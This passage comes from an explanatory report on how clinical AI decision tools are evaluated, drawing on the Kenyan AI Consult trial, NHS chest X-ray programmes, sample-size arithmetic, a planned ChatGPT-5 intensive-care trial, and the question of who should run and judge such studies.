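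The delays also held up the evaluation. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that in their first ten months of work they could not study how staff used the tools, because too few trusts had switched them on. They left this to a second phase.

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) found that staff liked the tools in that phase, but that the effects varied between trusts for unclear reasons. Costs fell slightly compared with the period before, and the gains in patients' health were negligible. Many trusts lacked the data to tell whether the tools were helping. One had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

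By June 2026, the tools were available in half of England's trusts, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The government plans to extend them to every trust by 2029.

### What happened to patients in Kenya

Better administration would shorten the set-up but not reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The Kenyan trial shows why that number can be large. It took place in 16 primary-care clinics, not hospitals, and most of the patients had a fever or an infection. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

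The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Agweyu and colleagues report 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 among 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent).

Statistical adjustment reversed the result. The odds of failure were then 23 per cent lower with the tool, though the data were compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If patients at some clinics do worse regardless of who treats them, the raw totals are misleading, and the adjustment corrects for this.

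NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the trial's result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted. Before adjustment, slightly more patients in the group with the tool had a treatment failure, so it would be unwise to read the trial as a near success.

Effects on the officers' work were clearer. Reviewers read notes from both groups and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than what they did. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever or in treatment of high blood pressure, but these comparisons involved far fewer patients.

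Independent reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why patients' outcomes need large trials

The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, which few tools could be expected to achieve. Their best estimate of the actual effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent.

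Suppose a new trial set out to detect a fall of that size. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For two equal groups, an approximate formula is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ is the rate with it. If *p*₁ is 0.020 and *p*₂ is 0.015, each group needs about 10,800 patients.

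In groups of that size, the expected number of failures is 216 without the tool and 162 with it, a difference of 54. Even if the tool did nothing, chance would typically produce a difference of about 19, so the expected difference is 2.8 times the typical chance difference. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 times the typical chance difference to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives the trial its 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The 7.85 in the formula is 2.8 squared, before rounding.

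The number of patients depends heavily on how common the outcome is and how much it changes:

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 |

These figures are calculated as if patients' outcomes were independent of one another. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 to account for patients who share a clinician. With that adjustment, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent would take about 32,400 patients in total. The trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of that size. Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than they had expected, but the rate in the comparison group matched the rate they had planned for. The main problem was that they had planned for a larger effect.

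The last row of the table is close to the rates of hospital admission or death in the trial. During the trial, its sponsor asked two academics how many more patients it would need to study such events. They concluded it would need more than 100,000, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At the original trial's pace, its 16 clinics would take more than three years to enrol that many. About 230 similar clinics could enrol them in 12 weeks, but each added clinic needs permission, installation and training.

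England is running a large trial of AI in breast screening, where most women do not have cancer. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

Hospital trials can be smaller, because hospital patients are sicker and more often have bad outcomes. If 20 per cent of patients on a ward develop kidney failure and a tool reduces this to 15 per cent, a trial needs only about 900 patients per group, before any increase to account for patients who share clinicians. But a hospital can't assume an effect that large just to make the trial affordable.

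### Measures that change sooner

A team can save time by measuring something more common than harm to patients, such as prescribing errors. NYU Langone's rapid tests of alerts depend on this kind of measure.

The required sample is much smaller when the outcome is treatment errors, as in Penda's earlier study. Outside physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of its 39,849 visits and found 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer for every 14 visits. Those figures imply that the reviewers found an error in roughly 55 per cent of visits without the tool and 48 per cent with it. Detecting a difference that large takes about 800 reviewed visits per group, again before allowing for visits that share a clinician.

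But in the same study, 3.8 per cent of the patients reached by telephone said they were not feeling better after seeing a clinician with the tool, compared with 4.3 per cent of those who saw a clinician without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone can recover even when clinicians make errors in half of all visits, partly because some of what the reviewers counted as errors, such as a missing follow-up plan, rarely makes anyone ill within a week. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, also pointed out in the University of Birmingham announcement that many people who visit a primary-care clinic would get better anyway.

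Fewer errors may still help patients over a longer period, or help the few who are seriously ill, such as the infant with the suspected heart defect. But an error count cannot show how large that benefit is.

Measuring only how much a tool speeds up one step can be just as misleading. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. The trial tested software that moves abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed significantly sooner because the software did not speed up the later steps. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested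 by family doctors.

The government announced its expansion of the chest-imaging programme less than three months later. Digital Health reports early data showing that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". The two figures may not cover the same kinds of cases, and they again measure speed. The tools can also point out abnormalities that a radiologist might miss. LungIMPACT did not test this, so its result is not enough to judge the whole programme.

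An intermediate measure is most useful when researchers already know how it relates to patients' health. If a drug is known to damage failing kidneys, a drop in prescriptions to at-risk patients is a good sign. A rise in the number of prescriptions that doctors change is a much weaker sign, because some of the changes may be for the worse.

### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned American trial to measure errors in patients far sicker than those in Kenya. Researchers will randomly assign 1,000 adults entering intensive care at community hospitals in Massachusetts to usual care or to care with advice from ChatGPT-5. For the second group, the team will submit admission records to the model with identifying details removed, and doctors will receive a list of possible diagnoses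 and suggested treatments.

The main measure is the proportion of patients with at least one important error in diagnosis or treatment during the first seven days. Reviewers will check patients' records for these errors without knowing which group each patient was in. The team will also count deaths within 90 days.

With 500 patients per group, the trial is a reasonable size for measuring important errors but small for measuring deaths. If 30 per cent of patients normally experienced an important error, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 22 per cent. If 25 per cent normally died, deaths would have to fall below 18 per cent for a similar chance of detection, and few treatments in intensive care save that many lives. The trial also assigns patients rather than doctors to groups, so doctors may apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group,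 making any difference harder to detect.

The trial *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* was due to start on 31 December 2025, finish collecting its main results in December 2028 and end in June 2029, according to its registry entry. In May 2026, it was still listed as not yet recruiting, but the sponsor had not updated the entry since December, so the trial may already have started.

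Enrolment accounts for nearly all of this timetable. The plan allows three years to enrol 1,000 patients, or about 28 a month, whereas the Kenyan clinics enrolled more than 100 a day. The trial is starting with two hospitals. If 12 hospitals each enrolled patients at the same rate as these two, enrolment could take six months, followed by the same 90 days of follow-up, but the team would first have to arrange the trial at ten more hospitals.

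### When a newer model arrives first

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, less than a year after the planned start of the ChatGPT-5 trial and more than two and a half years before its planned end. A hospital that reads the results in 2029 will probably not want to use ChatGPT-5 and may not be able to.

The Kenyan trial had the same problem on a shorter timetable. Newer models had overtaken the one it tested, GPT-4o, well before the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark", a record of how well the tool worked at the time. They report using the May 2025 release, but the first patients enrolled in April. Either the model changed in the opening weeks or the date is wrong, so researchers need to record carefully which version they test.

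A result about an old model can still be useful, because much of what a trial measures depends little on the model. In Kenya, the expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel thought 716 of their 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model could improve the warnings that the panel rated poorly and might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but it would not by itself make busy officers act on good advice.

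A more capable model can be a worse choice if it is slow. Penda thought reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might handle difficult questions better, but it preferred GPT-4o for its speed, since advice is of little use once the patient has left the room.

How far an old result applies to a new model depends on why the old one succeeded or failed. If the intensive-care trial shows no benefit because doctors ignored sound advice, a hospital should expect the same from a newer model that presents its advice in the same way. But if doctors followed the advice and it was often wrong, a more accurate model is worth testing. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from error rates alone, so they should also record the advice and what doctors did with it. The Massachusetts team plans to ask doctors in the AI group whether the advice changed their decisions.

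Even if the old model helped, a hospital still needs to check that its replacement has not introduced new mistakes. It can do part of this check quickly. The Massachusetts team will also generate advice for the usual-care patients but hide it from their doctors. By the end of the study, the team should have up to 1,000 admissions whose main diagnosis the reviewers have settled. If the permissions allow it, the team could run a new model on the same admissions and compare its diagnoses with the old model's, without enrolling anyone new. A small supervised study could then show whether doctors respond differently to the new model.

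The old trial also makes the next one easier to plan, even if the next one tests a different model from GPT-4o. Researchers designing a similar trial in primary care now know that about 2 per cent of patients at clinics like Penda's have a treatment failure, and that 9,000 patients are too few to detect a modest improvement.

### How many trials there are

Few language models have reached a randomised trial with real patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 gave the models exam-style questions and 1,857 used simulated cases. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, about one in 240 of all the studies.

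The 19 trials cover all clinical uses of language models, including talking to patients, so probably fewer tested decision tools. They exclude randomised experiments on written cases. Chen and colleagues used language models to sort the studies, which may have caused some mistakes, though hardly enough to change the overall finding.

Since the search ended, journals have published at least three more trials in 2026: the Kenyan trial and two chatbot trials that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Trials are still very few compared with the thousands of other studies. This is partly because trials are slow, but also because a researcher who can test a model on exam questions in an afternoon has less incentive to spend a year arranging a trial.

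*Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* found 23 relevant trials on the American trial registry in March 2025, none of which had reported results. They may not have had enough time to finish. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and a trial that began that month and took as long as the intensive-care study would not have finished until the spring of 2026.

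## Who should run the evaluation

However long an evaluation takes, somebody has to run it. According to the last of the four constraints, this must be a healthcare professional and not a designer. But running an evaluation combines at least four jobs, which a team can give to different people:

1. Someone takes legal responsibility for the study and can stop it.
2. Someone deals with the patients, asks for their consent and looks after them if anything goes wrong.
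3. Someone collects observations, for instance by standing on the ward and noting when a nurse closes the kidney alert unread.
4. Someone judges the results, such as whether a doctor was right to stop a drug.

### What the rules reserve to clinicians

The European Union has one of the clearest rules on the first job. When a team tests software that counts as a medical device, the investigator must belong to a profession that the country recognises as qualifying for the role because of its scientific knowledge and experience in patient care. The investigator need not be a doctor, but a designer who has never cared for patients cannot take the role. A doctor, or another person entitled by national law to provide the relevant care, must also be responsible for the participants' treatment. Other team members need education, training or experience suited to their tasks. A designer with some preparation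 could therefore take notes on the ward while an investigator takes responsibility for the study.

American rules require the sponsor of a device study to choose investigators whose training and experience qualify them to test the device, but they do not specify a profession. A hospital may still have its own policy that a clinician must lead every study on its wards.

The Declaration of Helsinki has become less strict about who may supervise medical research. The version that Coyle and Doherty cited in 2009 required "a clinically competent medical person", while the 2024 version accepts a qualified "physician or other researcher". Their claim that health professionals would conduct the evaluation therefore had more formal support in 2009 than it would today.

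Only clinicians may treat patients, but other people can do some of the second job. The NHS trust whose procedure is described earlier lets outside researchers observe or interview adult patients after a criminal record check. Mental health services are more restrictive. Coyle and Doherty write that designers may get limited contact with adults who have mild difficulties, but often none with children or people who are more seriously ill.

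None of these rules restricts the third and fourth jobs to clinicians. When designers aren't allowed to watch or help judge, it is usually because of custom, a local policy or a promise of confidentiality to patients.

### What clinicians notice

Clinicians can tell when apparent success is a bad sign. In the six-month study of the detective game, one therapist described a very troubled girl who was not engaging with any of the staff. The game got her to think about some of her problems, but she shut the therapist out by dealing only with the computer. Another therapist's client, who liked computer games, played to collect the keys that let him move on and paid little attention to the content. A designer watching either session might have counted the teenager's absorption in the game as a good result.

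The therapists also worked out better ways to use the game. One made a rule that she and the child would read each question aloud and talk about it before typing anything. If they were going too fast, they would stop the game and continue on paper. Coyle and Doherty think every clinical study should collect and share such rules.

Clinicians who run an evaluation on a hospital ward can also step in when the tool is wrong. If a junior doctor is about to stop a vital drug because of a wrong kidney prediction, a senior doctor will probably notice and prevent it, while a designer might record that the doctor followed the advice. Clinicians also answer to a professional body that can end their careers, which gives patients some protection.

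Colleagues are more likely to cooperate when a respected clinician leads the study, but they may be less frank about the tool. Mid-level staff in the heart-pump study hesitated to contradict physicians about patients, and they might be just as reluctant to tell a senior surgeon that software he favours is not useful.

### What designers notice

Designers are trained to watch people use things, and they look for problems that users no longer mention. A nurse may say in an interview that the tool works fine, even though she copies the kidney score onto a slip of paper because the computer logs her out before she reaches the bedside. Users also cannot report problems they are unaware of. The New York nurses who kept dismissing the flu alert, for example, did not know they had misunderstood the button.

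Medical researchers have often left out this kind of observation. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials of decision tools from 1973 to 2004. Only 13 of the trials examined how the tool affected clinicians' workflow, and in more than half of those, the tool took more time and effort than paper. Only 34 of the 100 described pilot testing with users beforehand.

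Someone other than a designer can do the observing. Penda's own staff, for example, noticed the delays in AI Consult. It helps if the observer has no patients to treat during the session, since a therapist listening to a distressed child cannot also record every click.

A large trial also needs a methodologist who knows the biases peculiar to decision tools, as Wyatt (2024) points out in *Improving the impact of AI in practice*. One is the carryover effect, in which doctors apply what the tool has taught them to patients in the comparison group. Another is the checklist effect, in which filling in a structured form improves decisions even if the software's advice adds nothing. A third is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know someone is studying them. A medical or design degree is unlikely to cover all of these.

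### Coyle's two stages

Coyle's doctoral thesis, *Adaptable design for talk-based mental health interventions* (2008), describes one way to divide the work into two overlapping stages. In the first, designers lead the development of a flexible system. In the second, therapists adapt the system to their own methods and clients, and then evaluate it. Coyle considers good communication between designers and therapists essential.

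Because designers cannot enter the therapy room, this arrangement lets therapists make some revisions to the tool themselves. A therapist whose client is afraid of the police could replace the game's policeman the same week. But therapists can change only what the designers have made adjustable. New characters would not have helped one therapist in the game study, whose main difficulty was that the game worked towards set goals. She practised narrative therapy, which does not. She said that she would love to have a repertoire of games and would probably use this one least.

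Adaptation also makes the results harder to interpret. If eight therapists each adapt the game and use it with three clients, the study may have tested eight versions of the game on three people each. The team can still learn whether an adaptable system is useful in general, but they will learn very little about any particular version.

For the kidney tool, a ward could safely choose when the alert appears and who receives it. Allowing it to change the alert threshold is riskier, because a ward that raises the threshold to get fewer alerts will miss patients. The developers could let the ward choose from a few thresholds they have already checked in a silent trial.

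### Second-hand observations

Under Coyle's arrangement, designers depend on what clinicians tell them, as they did in the game study, where most of the therapists did not use the adolescents' questionnaire. The designers learned about the girl who drew back from the policeman because two therapists were comparing clients' reactions at a workshop, and one of them mimed the girl moving away from the computer.

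Miming a reaction shows little of what caused it. The policeman, Detective Spade, talks about the importance of backup and asks players which relatives and friends support them. That question might have been as upsetting as the uniform for a girl referred by a court. A designer in the room could have seen whether she withdrew when he appeared, which would call for a new character, or when he began to ask about her family, which would call for a new question.

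Second-hand reports are also selective, because therapists remember a striking session but forget a small delay that occurs in every session. Some therapists gave neutral answers about whether the game helped engage clients, and one of them explained that they had not used it enough to form a view. On a questionnaire, that neutral answer looks the same as one from a therapist who used the game often and found that it made no difference.

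Kulp and Sarcevic had a similar difficulty with the research coordinators in their trauma-checklist project. If patients and the hospital agree, software can fill some of the gaps by recording when users pause, go back or give up, without anyone else entering the room. The designers would still not know why a user paused, but they could ask the clinician about a particular moment the same afternoon instead of asking for general impressions months later.

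### When developers test their own tools

In many trials, the people who built the tool also evaluate it, and they tend to report better results. Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 trials, 72 of which had a developer of the tool as an author. Clinicians' performance improved in 74 per cent of those trials, compared with 28 per cent of the others, where improvement meant that at least half of a trial's measures of performance improved significantly. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because at most 28 of the trials were run by outsiders.

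Garg and colleagues suggest several explanations. Developers may be biased, judging outcomes generously or publishing only their successes. They may also actually get better results, because they build software that fits the hospital better, provide training and technical help, and inspire colleagues with their enthusiasm. Most of the tools were built in-house, so the developer often worked in the same building.

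Under either explanation, a hospital that buys a tool should expect less benefit than the developer reported. The benefit was never that large if the result was biased. If the benefit came from the developer's support, the hospital will get the same benefit only if it gets the same support.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 162 randomised trials published up to early 2010. The odds of success were 4.35 times as high when developers evaluated their own system, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 11.4. If 30 per cent of outsiders' trials succeeded, for example, about 65 per cent of developers' trials would. The analysis adjusted for three other features, including whether clinicians had to give a reason for rejecting advice, so those features do not explain the gap. It could not adjust for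 how much help the developers gave. Garg also co-wrote this analysis, and it probably shares many trials with the earlier review, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

These tools mostly applied written rules, and the figures are now history. Recent research on AI says more about how often developers take part than about what difference it makes:

| Source | Studies covered | Independent of the developer or manufacturer |
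|---|---|---|
| Antonissen and colleagues | 421 papers on AI products for radiology, added since a 2020 review | 45% |
| *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* | 131 studies of AI for eye images | 38% |

The first row comes from Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. The 2020 review found 49 per cent, and the fall since then could be due to chance. Both rows concern image analysis, and most of the studies measured accuracy, not the effect on care. For decision tools in primary care, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found only 11 studies, and industry had funded five of them.

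*Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions* compares the results of trials with and without developer involvement, but it covers health apps and websites for nutrition, maternal health, mental health and sleep. Developers took part in 73 per cent of its 229 trials, and the odds of a significant result were 1.23 times as high in those trials (reported range 1.16 to 1.31). That range looks far too narrow. If about half the trials in each group had significant results, a comparison of 229 trials would normally give a range of about 0.7 to 2.2. The analysis weighted trials by number of participants, which may have made the result seem more certain than it is. Developers were also more likely to register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. The large gap in the older trials may therefore not apply to newer products.

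*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, cites a study of 190 randomised trials that found more positive results in trials whose authors declared conflicts of interest. The guideline treats a conflict as a risk of influence, not proof of wrongdoing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors describe what they did to reduce that risk.

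A good precaution is to have the developer install and support the tool while outsiders collect and judge the results. Patients and clinicians then get the tool at its best, and the developer has little opportunity to make the results look better than they are.

### Who did what in the Kenyan trial

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult came close to this arrangement. Agweyu and colleagues list who was responsible for each part:

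| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Paying for the trial | The Gates Foundation |
| Sponsoring it | PATH, a non-profit health organisation in Seattle |
| Designing it | Researchers in Kenya and Britain, with staff from PATH and Penda Health |
| Running the tool and extracting the records | Mainly Penda |
| Asking patients for consent and phoning them later | Trained research assistants |
| Judging treatment failures | Six family doctors from outside the team |
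| Analysing the results | Statisticians in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham |
| Watching for harm | An independent safety board |

OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was building the tool. Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this help. Neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation had any role in designing the study or analysing its data.

Penda had the most influence on the design, because the two authors with stock options in the company helped plan the methods. They could in principle have favoured outcomes that suited the tool, but the main outcome, treatment failure, was demanding. Research assistants collected most of the data on it by phone, and neither they nor the patients knew which group each patient was in. The clinical officers did know, but unlike the therapists in the game study, they did not rate their own success.

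The safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Research assistants from outside Penda looked for possible harms, and the family doctors made the final decision about whether the tool had caused them.

Penda and OpenAI ran the earlier study of the same tool themselves, so comparing the two results is a small test of developer bias. Both studies found better treatment decisions but no clear benefit to patients. The developers do not seem to have exaggerated, perhaps partly because they used outside physicians to count the errors.

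### When clinicians disagree

The fourth job, judging results, often goes to clinicians because it requires medical knowledge. But clinicians can reach different conclusions about the same AI output. In the Kenyan trial, the panel approved of most of the tool's serious warnings but disagreed with most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow them.

This does not show that the officers were usually wrong. Some may have ignored a warning because they were in a hurry, not because they disagreed with it. Others may have known something that was not in the notes because, unlike the panel, they had examined the patient.

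Missing information also seems to cause disagreement among doctors reading the same text. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas studied physicians' verdicts on chatbots' answers to health questions. The physicians tended to agree about answers that were clearly good or bad and disagree about those in between. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the case lacked context or its wording was ambiguous. Giving judges fuller case notes may therefore improve evaluations more than recruiting better judges.

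The usual remedy is a panel. In Kenya, if the two doctors reviewing a treatment failure disagreed, they discussed the case, and a third doctor decided if they still could not agree. Suppose that each doctor alone would be right 85 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the third doctor settles every disagreement, the calculation is:

- Both doctors are right in 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent of cases.
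- They disagree in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26 per cent, and the third doctor gets 85 per cent of these right, which adds about 22 per cent.
- The panel is therefore right in about 94 per cent of cases.

The panel makes fewer than half as many mistakes as one doctor. The improvement is smaller if the doctors make the same mistakes, for example because the notes leave out a symptom. Discussion can also hide disagreement when one doctor defers to another, so a trial should report how often the doctors disagreed before they talked.

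If judges do not know which patients had the tool, their mistakes should not favour either group, though they may still disagree. The doctors who judged treatment failures in Kenya did not see the tool's advice either. Blinding is harder when judges rate the clinicians' notes, because a reviewer who has read a few hundred might start to recognise wording copied from AI Consult.

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but the reviewers judged only seven of the 31 to be at low risk of bias. A common concern was how the trials measured outcomes.

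### Hospitals that test for themselves

A hospital can also check a tool before relying on it, whoever ran the original trial. The US government's health-IT office supports an annual survey that asks hospitals whether they do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong and colleagues, one of them from that office, reports the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias, such as worse predictions for some groups of patients.

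Most of the hospitals that used models got them from the company that supplied their electronic health record. If such a hospital doesn't test them, it has to trust the developer's figures or results from elsewhere. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. A small independent hospital may have no one on staff who can extract the records and compare predictions with outcomes.

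A small hospital can't safely copy a larger neighbour's alert threshold, as results from the second Epic sepsis model showed. But several small hospitals could share an analyst, or ask a university to run a silent trial for all of them. Some useful checks, such as the Emory team's manual review of records, need clinicians more than statisticians.
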